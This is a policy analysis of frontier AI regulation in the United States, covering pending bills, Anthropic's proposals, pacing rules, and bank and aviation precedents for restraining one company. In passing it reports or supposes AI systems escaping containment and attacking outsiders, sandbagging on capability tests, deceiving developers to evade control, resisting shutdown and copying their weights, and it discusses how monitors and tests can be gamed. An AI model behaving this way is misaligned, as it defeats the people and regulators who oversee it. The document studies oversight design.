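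Guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, a gap that the experts' preferred solution does not close. Judges may find it persuasive, but as Mondaq's analysis points out, private plaintiffs can still sue, and the subscribers have already done so. Informal approval from officials does not protect companies either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by pointing to government encouragement. The same would apply to any agreement on pace that the AI companies based on the voluntary accord they signed at the White House.

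A waiver passed by Congress would protect the companies but let them decide how fast AI should advance and which rivals to include. A law that set the limits itself would avoid both problems, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. One of the Chamber's experts recommended this, arguing that the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. By the end of November, Amodei was also asking for legislation.

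## Proposals for overseeing and pacing frontier developers

Most of the AI safety rules in force in December 2026 require companies to describe their own precautions and report accidents. None of the rules in force lets an official stop a training run or forbid a company from using an internal model. Three bills in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model, and one would also let them limit how fast capabilities grow.

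### What binds companies now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small amount for a frontier developer.

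Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, so they can promise very little. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and kept a different one for its real decisions. Companies also might not have to report an agent that escaped but hurt nobody. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade control.

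New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). The Illinois auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks of this kind.

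The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. But these duties apply only if a company offers the model in Europe, so the Commission has little power over a model that an American company trains at home and uses only for its own research there.

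The federal government relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

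The administration has gone beyond persuasion at least once. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Congress had passed no AI law that said when the government could do this or what a company had to show to have the suspension lifted.

### Three bills in Congress

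The three main federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in who does the testing and how early officials can step in.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
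| **Who is covered** | Developers that train models with over 10^26 operations and spend heavily on AI research (July version) | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What triggers action** | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Any planned release | Any planned release or internal use; a serious and immediate danger |
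| **What officials could block** | Dangerous models | Release without approval | Release of dangerous models; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |
| **Status and start** | July bill introduced; November revision published in outline | Introduced | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal. It would require companies to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Hashim and colleagues point out that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so reviewers would have no common standard to hold companies to.

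It has also lost some Republican support. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the July version with Trahan but is not formally on the revised bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

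The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That puts the burden on the company instead of making officials find the danger first. However, a company that never released its best model would never have to apply. Schiff's other idea could cover part of this gap. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the senator called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

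The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with internal models. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

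The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would start early, but the limits on growth would take 18 months to start. A company that finishes a model every three months would finish six in that time.

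### From Anthropic's draft bill to Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's requests have grown stronger during 2026. In June its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to airliners in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block the release of any model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong.

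The draft bill that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in October was narrower. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and would override some state laws.

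Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The argument is sound if other agencies have usable powers today, as the suspension in June suggests. The requirement to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the court would need evidence of imminent catastrophe, and testers rarely find evidence that clear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

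Six weeks later Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out, they are:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
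3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability until its safety had improved to match.

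The second principle matters most for a company that keeps its best model internal, because it would let regulators act before release. The October draft let a court suspend a model only on evidence of imminent catastrophe. Amodei now also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

### Stop orders and licences

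The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

But the act would not have covered the incident that prompted it, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out. That exclusion is sensible while the model stays inside the test environment, since companies need to provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, but it makes no sense once the model has got out and attacked somebody.

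California's government published a plan in the autumn for dealing with loss of control over AI models. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, usually within two days instead of 15. They would also have to test their shutdown plans against a model that resists shutdown or copies its weights elsewhere. If danger was imminent and the company had not acted, the state could order an immediate shutdown. These are recommendations to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

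Officials can issue a stop order only after they learn of a danger, whereas licensing takes effect earlier. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, fell between the two. It would have forbidden a company to release or use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models.

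A government can also license companies instead of models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth at least $1 billion to obtain a charter from Congress, modeled on national bank charters, and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan never defines an "AI company", which matters because almost every large software business trains or sells some AI. The plan would also put union seats on boards and ban companies from owning both models and the infrastructure they run on. These changes would restructure the industry, and Congress could license frontier models without most of them.

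Any licensing system depends on having enough capable staff to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal assessment requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The workload may still be manageable. If roughly five frontier developers each produce about four major models a year, officials would have around 20 to assess annually, plus smaller updates.

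### Capability thresholds and prediction loss

Amodei would rather set thresholds based on what a model can do than limit computing power. A company could keep improving a model until it reached a set level in an area such as hacking or AI research, and would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough. He would let a qualified agency choose the levels and has suggested no numbers, so the proposal could turn out strict or almost meaningless.

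One possible measure is prediction loss, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants every developer to share. A regulator could set a threshold, and once a model's loss on an agreed set of documents fell below it, the company would have to stop and satisfy the regulator before training a better model.

Prediction loss is attractive for this purpose because a company can measure it while a model is still in training. An evaluator with access to the training run could see it months before release, without having to guess how well the model might do at thousands of tasks. Prediction loss also changes gradually, so officials could anticipate when a model would reach a threshold.

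A loss threshold would miss improvements made after pretraining, though. If a regulator had set a threshold just below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI might have got as far as GPT-5.2 without crossing it. A company might also leave certain material out of pretraining and teach the model the same skills later. So a loss threshold could give early warning about new base models, but officials would still need to test the finished models.

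Those tests can be gamed too. The nonprofit AI Futures Project expects that companies might train a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on tests of AI research. It thinks evaluators could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's records for signs of sandbagging. Both checks require deep access to the company.

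A more modest bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would track the same abilities. It would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would impose no limits, but regulators would need this information to set a sensible threshold.

### Embedded evaluators

None of these rules can be applied to an internal model unless an outsider can see it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks rather than waiting for the annual accounts. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI followed.

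Mowshowitz finds that practice has fallen short of the promise, since neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and sharing everything is expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing to hide. A law could settle this by stating what evaluators may see and setting penalties for evaluators who leak it.

It also matters who employs the evaluators. Under Anthropic's October draft, a company could pay its own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who was too strict might still not get the next contract. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. But private evaluators can pay the salaries that people with frontier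 experience expect.

California's plan would license independent evaluators and let the state see their findings without redactions. This would be a large change, since Anthropic could redact METR's public report. The plan would also make the company prove that it complied, and a court could bar it from developing further models until it did.

An evaluator who can only write reports cannot slow a developer down. The reports matter if someone with the power to block a model reads them and has a standard to apply. Mowshowitz doubts that, without a standard, anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

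### How much a waiting period slows research

The waiting period is the only one of Amodei's five principles that includes a number. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and assume for now that all its research stops during the wait. A wait of w days makes each cycle 90 + w days long, so the company completes 365/(90 + w) generations a year. That is about 4.1 with no wait, 3.5 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself, 2.4 with 60 days and 2.0 with 90 days.

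The rule slows the company by less than the full wait, because it restricts only the new model and research can continue with the previous one. If the new model would make research k times as fast, then w days of work with the old model achieve what the new one would have achieved in w/k days, so the wait sets the company back only w(1 − 1/k) days. With k at 1.2, a 60-day wait sets it back ten days.

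| Length of wait | Generations a year if research stops | If the new model would double research speed | If the new model would add 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The last column is probably closest to the present. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If that doubling was spread evenly over four model generations in a year, each generation sped up progress by about 20 percent, and a 90-day wait would reduce progress by about a seventh, not by half. A wait slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research, because the old model is then a poorer substitute for the new one. A waiting period would therefore have little effect in ordinary times and more during the runaway progress that worries Amodei.

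The reason for the rule is only partly about speed. A wait also gives people time to find out whether a new model is misaligned before it can influence the next one. Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a model from starting work on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Companies could weaken the rule in several ways. Staff can use a model before its training ends, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, so a waiting period that began at the end of training might begin too late. A company could delay declaring a model finished. It could also make many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, or start the next training run before the current model was ready, so that the wait overlapped with months of computing that needed little new research. Tech Trenches adds that under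 Anthropic's own version of the rule, Anthropic decides which research counts as forbidden capabilities work and which as exempt safety work.

Critics who want a halt consider the idea far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to pass the point of no return. A 14-day wait for each generation would then postpone disaster by 84 days. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

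By the same arithmetic, six 90-day waits would gain a worthwhile 540 days. But this calculation, like Häggström's, assumes that research stops during each wait. If older models continued the research and each new model would have sped it up by only 20 percent, the six waits would gain 90 days in total. Häggström's calculation therefore probably overstates the effect of even Anthropic's 14-day rule.

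The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At the present pace, that would keep researchers about three generations behind the newest model. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would remove much of the advantage of keeping a model internal. Like the waiting period, the rule would matter most if AI progress became very fast, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

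### Limiting computing power or risk

The nine-month rule is one of four options in AI Futures Project's plan for domestic pacing. The simplest option, which the project regards as a stopgap, is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. They could not train anything new, but people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile data to train on later.

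Another option is to require a company to divide up its computing power, perhaps with at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent to develop more capable models. The company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the 25 percent. This would discourage it from passing off capability research as safety work, because competitors could read the results.

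Auditors would also have to watch the 70 percent, because a company could pay a customer to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both practices. It admits that too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of the research, so it would start the safety share at only 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

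A deeper weakness, which the project acknowledges, is that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. A slowdown is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with safety. Officials could tighten the shares as capabilities grew, but that would bring back the need to measure capability.

California's plan contains a version of this idea. Companies would report quarterly how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Wiblin values this part of the plan most. He warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot escape the definition by relabelling the work. He also notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he listed the parts of the plan he welcomed.

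AI Futures Project's preferred option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1 percent a month. Unlike a rule based only on speed, this would let a company move faster if it used safer methods. A company might also have to withdraw a model that it caught trying to influence its successor.

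If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of causing an AI takeover every month, the chance of a takeover within 17 months would be about 40 percent. The project accepts a number this high only because it imagines a 75 percent chance with no restraint. It contrasts this with aviation, where American rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The estimates would also be partly guesswork, because nobody has seen an AI takeover and assessors could not check their methods against past cases as aircraft regulators can. Companies would press assessors to lower their figures.

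### Which companies a rule should reach

A restraint fails if it doesn't cover the dangerous company, and a leading company that sells nothing can escape many of the usual tests for coverage. The Kill Switch Act applies only if training a system cost more than $100 million in computing and selling access to it brought in at least $500 million in the previous year, so even the world's most capable model would be exempt if its owner never sold access to it.

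| Coverage based on | How a company could avoid it | Whether it reaches a leader that releases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Use more efficient methods, or train on another model's answers | Yes, if the law covers training and internal use |
| The size of the company | Move research to affiliates or contractors | Yes if it counts research spending, no if it counts only sales |
| Measured capability | Train the model to fail the tests | Only if evaluators can test internal models |
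| Distance from rivals | Hide the best model, or stay just behind | Only if officials can test every rival's internal models |

Training compute is the most common test because officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. The July FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and a failed Utah bill all set the threshold at 10^26 operations (for the FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill, see Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But compute is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took far more compute to train than GPT-5 and was slightly less capable. Distillation also lets a company reach similar capability with much less compute.

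A fixed number therefore becomes outdated quickly, and changing it can be hard. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would stop an agency from quietly expanding its own authority, but a developer might make the old number irrelevant before Congress passes the resolution.

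Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, which covers large developers whatever model they train, avoids much of this. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research. Spending is harder to hide than capability because it leaves payroll records and invoices. Anthropic's June framework covered companies that trained very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Because of the spending threshold, it could cover a company that sold nothing.

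A rule based on spending might miss a small company with an unexpectedly good method, such as a cheap way to distill a leading model. It could also burden a large company whose models are years behind. Neither mistake is very serious if the rule only requires testing, since officials can add the small company once its models do well and leave the large one alone after it passes. A rule that stopped development would need a better measure of danger than spending.

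None of the three bills uses the gap between the leader and other companies, though it seems the natural basis for a leader-only rule. Officials would have to compare internal models across the whole industry to measure the gap, and the result could change with the next training run. The gap also doesn't measure safety. If two companies had dangerous models but were level with each other, the rule would restrain neither. The gap would be more useful as a reason to examine a company closely than as a limit on what the company may do.

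The most workable combination would use research spending to decide which companies the rules cover, and measured capability to decide what those companies may do. Officials would use the spending test to choose where to send evaluators, who could then find models unknown outside the company. Officials could then reach a secretive leader without first proving that it was the leader.

### Objections and the calendar

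Some critics think even the milder proposals go too far. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. Such exemptions address the worry about startups better than the worry about delay, since an understaffed licensing office would hold up a large company's harmless models along with its dangerous ones.

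Others think the proposals don't go far enough. AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances, and Representative Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control. With a ban, officials wouldn't have to choose a pace for development, but they would still have to decide which models it covered and inspect companies to enforce it, so it would require much of the same oversight as the other proposals.

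Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so a bill may have to survive a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter.

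California can act without Congress, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of its legislature. But a law passed there next year would normally take effect only in January 2028. Wiblin, who thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible by next summer, describes two faster routes. The legislature could pass an urgent measure, which needs a two-thirds vote and takes effect when the governor signs it. Or Becerra could call a special session, where a law would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

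## Restraining one company after a failure

Regulators of banks, aircraft makers and driverless cars already have powers like those in the pending AI bills. In the past decade they have used these powers to restrict individual companies whose controls had failed, without restricting their competitors.

### Wells Fargo, Boeing and Cruise

| | Wells Fargo | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Millions of fake accounts and weak risk management | A panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight | A driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and the company did not tell the regulator |
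| **Legal power** | Section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, with the bank's consent | Authority to approve production increases and certify each aircraft | California's vehicle code and permit rules |
| **Restriction** | No growth in assets beyond the level at the end of 2017 | No more than 38 aircraft a month | No driverless cars on public roads |
| **Condition for release** | Approved plans, carried out and then reviewed by outsiders | Quality problems resolved to the regulator's satisfaction | Faults corrected to the regulator's satisfaction |
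| **Duration** | Seven years and four months | 21 months at 38, then higher limits | Nearly 14 months, until the owner gave up |
| **Result** | The bank met the conditions | The limit rose to 42 and then 47 | The owner stopped funding robotaxis |

Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) attributes the abuses to a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, just under $2 trillion in assets. The Fed had never limited the growth of a whole firm, according to Texas Public Radio's *Fed Slaps Unusual Penalty On Wells Fargo Following 'Widespread Consumer Abuses'* (2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans.

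The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) barred Wells Fargo from letting its average assets over the current and previous quarters exceed its 2017 total without permission. The limit used a figure that the bank already reported every quarter. Wells Fargo agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge it in court. To end the limit, the bank had to write plans for its board and its risk management within 60 days, get the Fed to accept them, carry them out and pass an outside review.

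The order required that review by September 2018, but the limit stayed until June 2025, when the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that the bank had met all the conditions. The required steps were clear from the start, but the Fed decided how well the bank had to carry them out. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited the result to the bank's managers, its board and "strict supervision", as quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion.

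Boeing's case began on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused doorway tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX six minutes after take-off. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the panel were missing, according to *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without the required paperwork, so nobody inspected it after they closed it.

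The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On 24 January the FAA (2024) said it would also approve no increase in 737 MAX production until Boeing had resolved its quality problems, which extended the restrictions from aircraft that might already be dangerous to those Boeing had yet to build. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes a six-week audit, a 90-day deadline for Boeing to write a plan, and weekly meetings where senior officials reviewed the company's performance figures. Yamat and Funk (2025) reported that inspectors let Boeing raise production from 38 aircraft a month to 42 in October 2025, and AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA supported 47 the following May.

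The limit itself may have done less than the inspections. In 2024, the investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks pushed Boeing's output well below the limit of 38 planes a month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025). In autumn 2026, Boeing was taking longer than planned to reach a steady 47 a month because it could not make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*.

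Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its driverless permits 22 days after a crash in San Francisco. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. In its suspension order, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to mention the dragging when it met officials the day after the crash. The officials learned about the dragging from another agency.

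Cruise could keep testing its cars with a safety driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and requesting a hearing would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime. In December 2024, with the driverless permits still suspended, GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the business, not the suspension. But Cruise had spent more than a year without a driverless service in California while its rival Waymo kept operating there.

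### What made the orders workable

The Fed and the FAA already had staff who knew the companies firsthand. Bank examiners work on-site at large banks, and the FAA had inspectors at Boeing's factory and added more after the accident. California depended much more on what Cruise told it, so an incomplete account of the crash could mislead officials for days.

But inspectors don't always get problems fixed. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" lapses in the same process that left the panel without bolts. Evaluators embedded at an AI company could likewise notice that staff keep switching off a monitor but fail to make them leave it on.

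The Fed and the FAA also had quantities that were easy to count, though neither measured what had gone wrong. The number of aircraft Boeing builds, for example, does not measure whether bolts are missing. Limiting growth helps indirectly, by keeping a company from expanding faster than its controls improve and by making it costly to delay repairs. It does little about a product that is already dangerous, which is why the FAA also grounded aircraft.

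Another restriction on Boeing provides the most convincing test for when to lift one. After two fatal 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing certify that newly built MAX aircraft were safe to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. Their findings about production quality were comparable over eight months, so the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July 2026.

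An AI regulator could copy this by having the company and outside evaluators take turns testing the company's models. The regulator would trust the company's own tests again once they found as many problems as the evaluators' tests did. Officials would not have to judge whether the company's culture had improved, and the company would know what it had to do to regain that trust.

### Fixed triggers and rules for size

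All three orders depended on officials deciding to act. The Fed took 17 months to restrict Wells Fargo after two other regulators had penalised the bank over its sales practices. American banking law also has a system that leaves officials less choice, called prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991. It relies on capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. The U.S. Code sets out restrictions that tighten as capital falls:

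- **Undercapitalised.** The bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It may not increase its assets, open branches or enter a new line of business until the regulator accepts the plan, and then only in line with it.
- **Significantly undercapitalised.** The regulator must take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares, shrink or replace its managers.
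- **Critically undercapitalised.** The regulator must put the bank under outside control within 90 days, or record why another course would be better.

A bank that misses the deadline for its plan faces the restrictions of the next category down. The plan must also be realistic and likely to work, according to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2019), a manual from the agency that insures bank deposits. These rules bind officials as well as banks, so a regulator reluctant to confront a powerful bank cannot simply wait.

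However, a fixed trigger can measure the wrong thing. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital in 2022 but failed in March 2023. Relying on supervisors' judgment did not work either, since the GAO found that they had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. The GAO has asked Congress to add triggers based on risky practices, such as poor management, that would apply before a bank's capital suffers. Congress had not acted on this by February 2026, the GAO found.

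A trigger based on AI test scores could fail in the same way, because a model that recognises a test can look safe until it causes harm. A company's conduct is a better basis, because an outsider can establish whether the company ran a test without monitoring, missed a deadline or reported an escape late before anyone agrees on how dangerous its model is. Prompt corrective action also gives regulators some discretion, which an AI law could copy. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank with unsafe practices roughly as if its capital were one category lower.

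The largest banks also face stricter standing rules, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The Fed's Regulation YY, which the Wells Fargo order cites, requires them to manage risk across the whole firm. The very largest must also hold extra capital, and the amount rises as they grow and become more connected to other banks. These rules exist because a big bank's failure would hurt everyone else, whereas the Fed issued the Wells Fargo order because it had evidence that one bank's controls had already failed.

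For AI, this suggests that governments should inspect highly capable companies more closely and restrain a company after a failure. The banking rules cover a group of large banks, so a bank can't avoid them by staying in second place. A similar rule would give an AI company little reason to hide that it leads. But neither inspection nor restraint after a failure would stop a careful company from pulling far ahead, so the banking precedents support intervening for safety much better than intervening to limit a company's power.

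### What an AI regulator could limit

Training compute is the closest equivalent to Wells Fargo's assets. A regulator could freeze the amount a company uses at the previous quarter's level and check compliance against records of the company's chips. If better methods and more training compute each contribute half of progress, as in the example based on Cotra's assumptions, the company's AI would still improve at about half its normal speed. The freeze would do nothing about a dangerous model the company had already trained.

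New releases are easier to see than a company's internal work, and stopping them protects customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model OpenAI never planned to release. A company barred from selling its best model might also use the chips that would have served customers for research, so the restriction could speed up the work that most needs controls.

A limit on internal use would fit that kind of failure best. California let Cruise keep driving with a person ready to take over, and an AI regulator could similarly let a company study a new model in a sealed environment, with staff approving the model's actions, but forbid using it to develop a successor. Internal use is harder to count than aircraft, so embedded evaluators would need records of which model did each job. The rule would also have to bar the company from training an older, permitted model on the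 new model's answers.

A regulator would do best to start by restricting the company's internal use of its AI, then freeze its training compute if it could not prove it was complying, and stop releases when the danger reached customers or the public.

Any of these orders would have to be far shorter than the one for Wells Fargo, which lasted seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. A restriction that lasts longer than a company's lead puts a rival in front. Even prompt corrective action is slow for AI. A bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan and the regulator has 60 days to decide on it, for a total of 105 days. A company that trains a new model every 90 days would finish one before the decision.

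### A graduated trigger

The table illustrates how such a system might work for frontier developers, using invented numbers. A serious near miss here means that a model gets past a restriction meant to contain it, whether or not anybody is hurt.

| Step | Trigger | Consequence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Standing duties** | Research spending above a set amount | Admit embedded evaluators; report serious near misses within three days | Spending falls below that amount |
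| **2. Correction** | One serious near miss, reported on time | Contain the model; submit a repair plan within ten days | Evaluators confirm the repair |
| **3. Restriction** | The same cause again within a year, a late report or a missed deadline | No new model may do AI research; training compute frozen at last quarter's level | The company's tests and the evaluators' tests give comparable results for 30 days |
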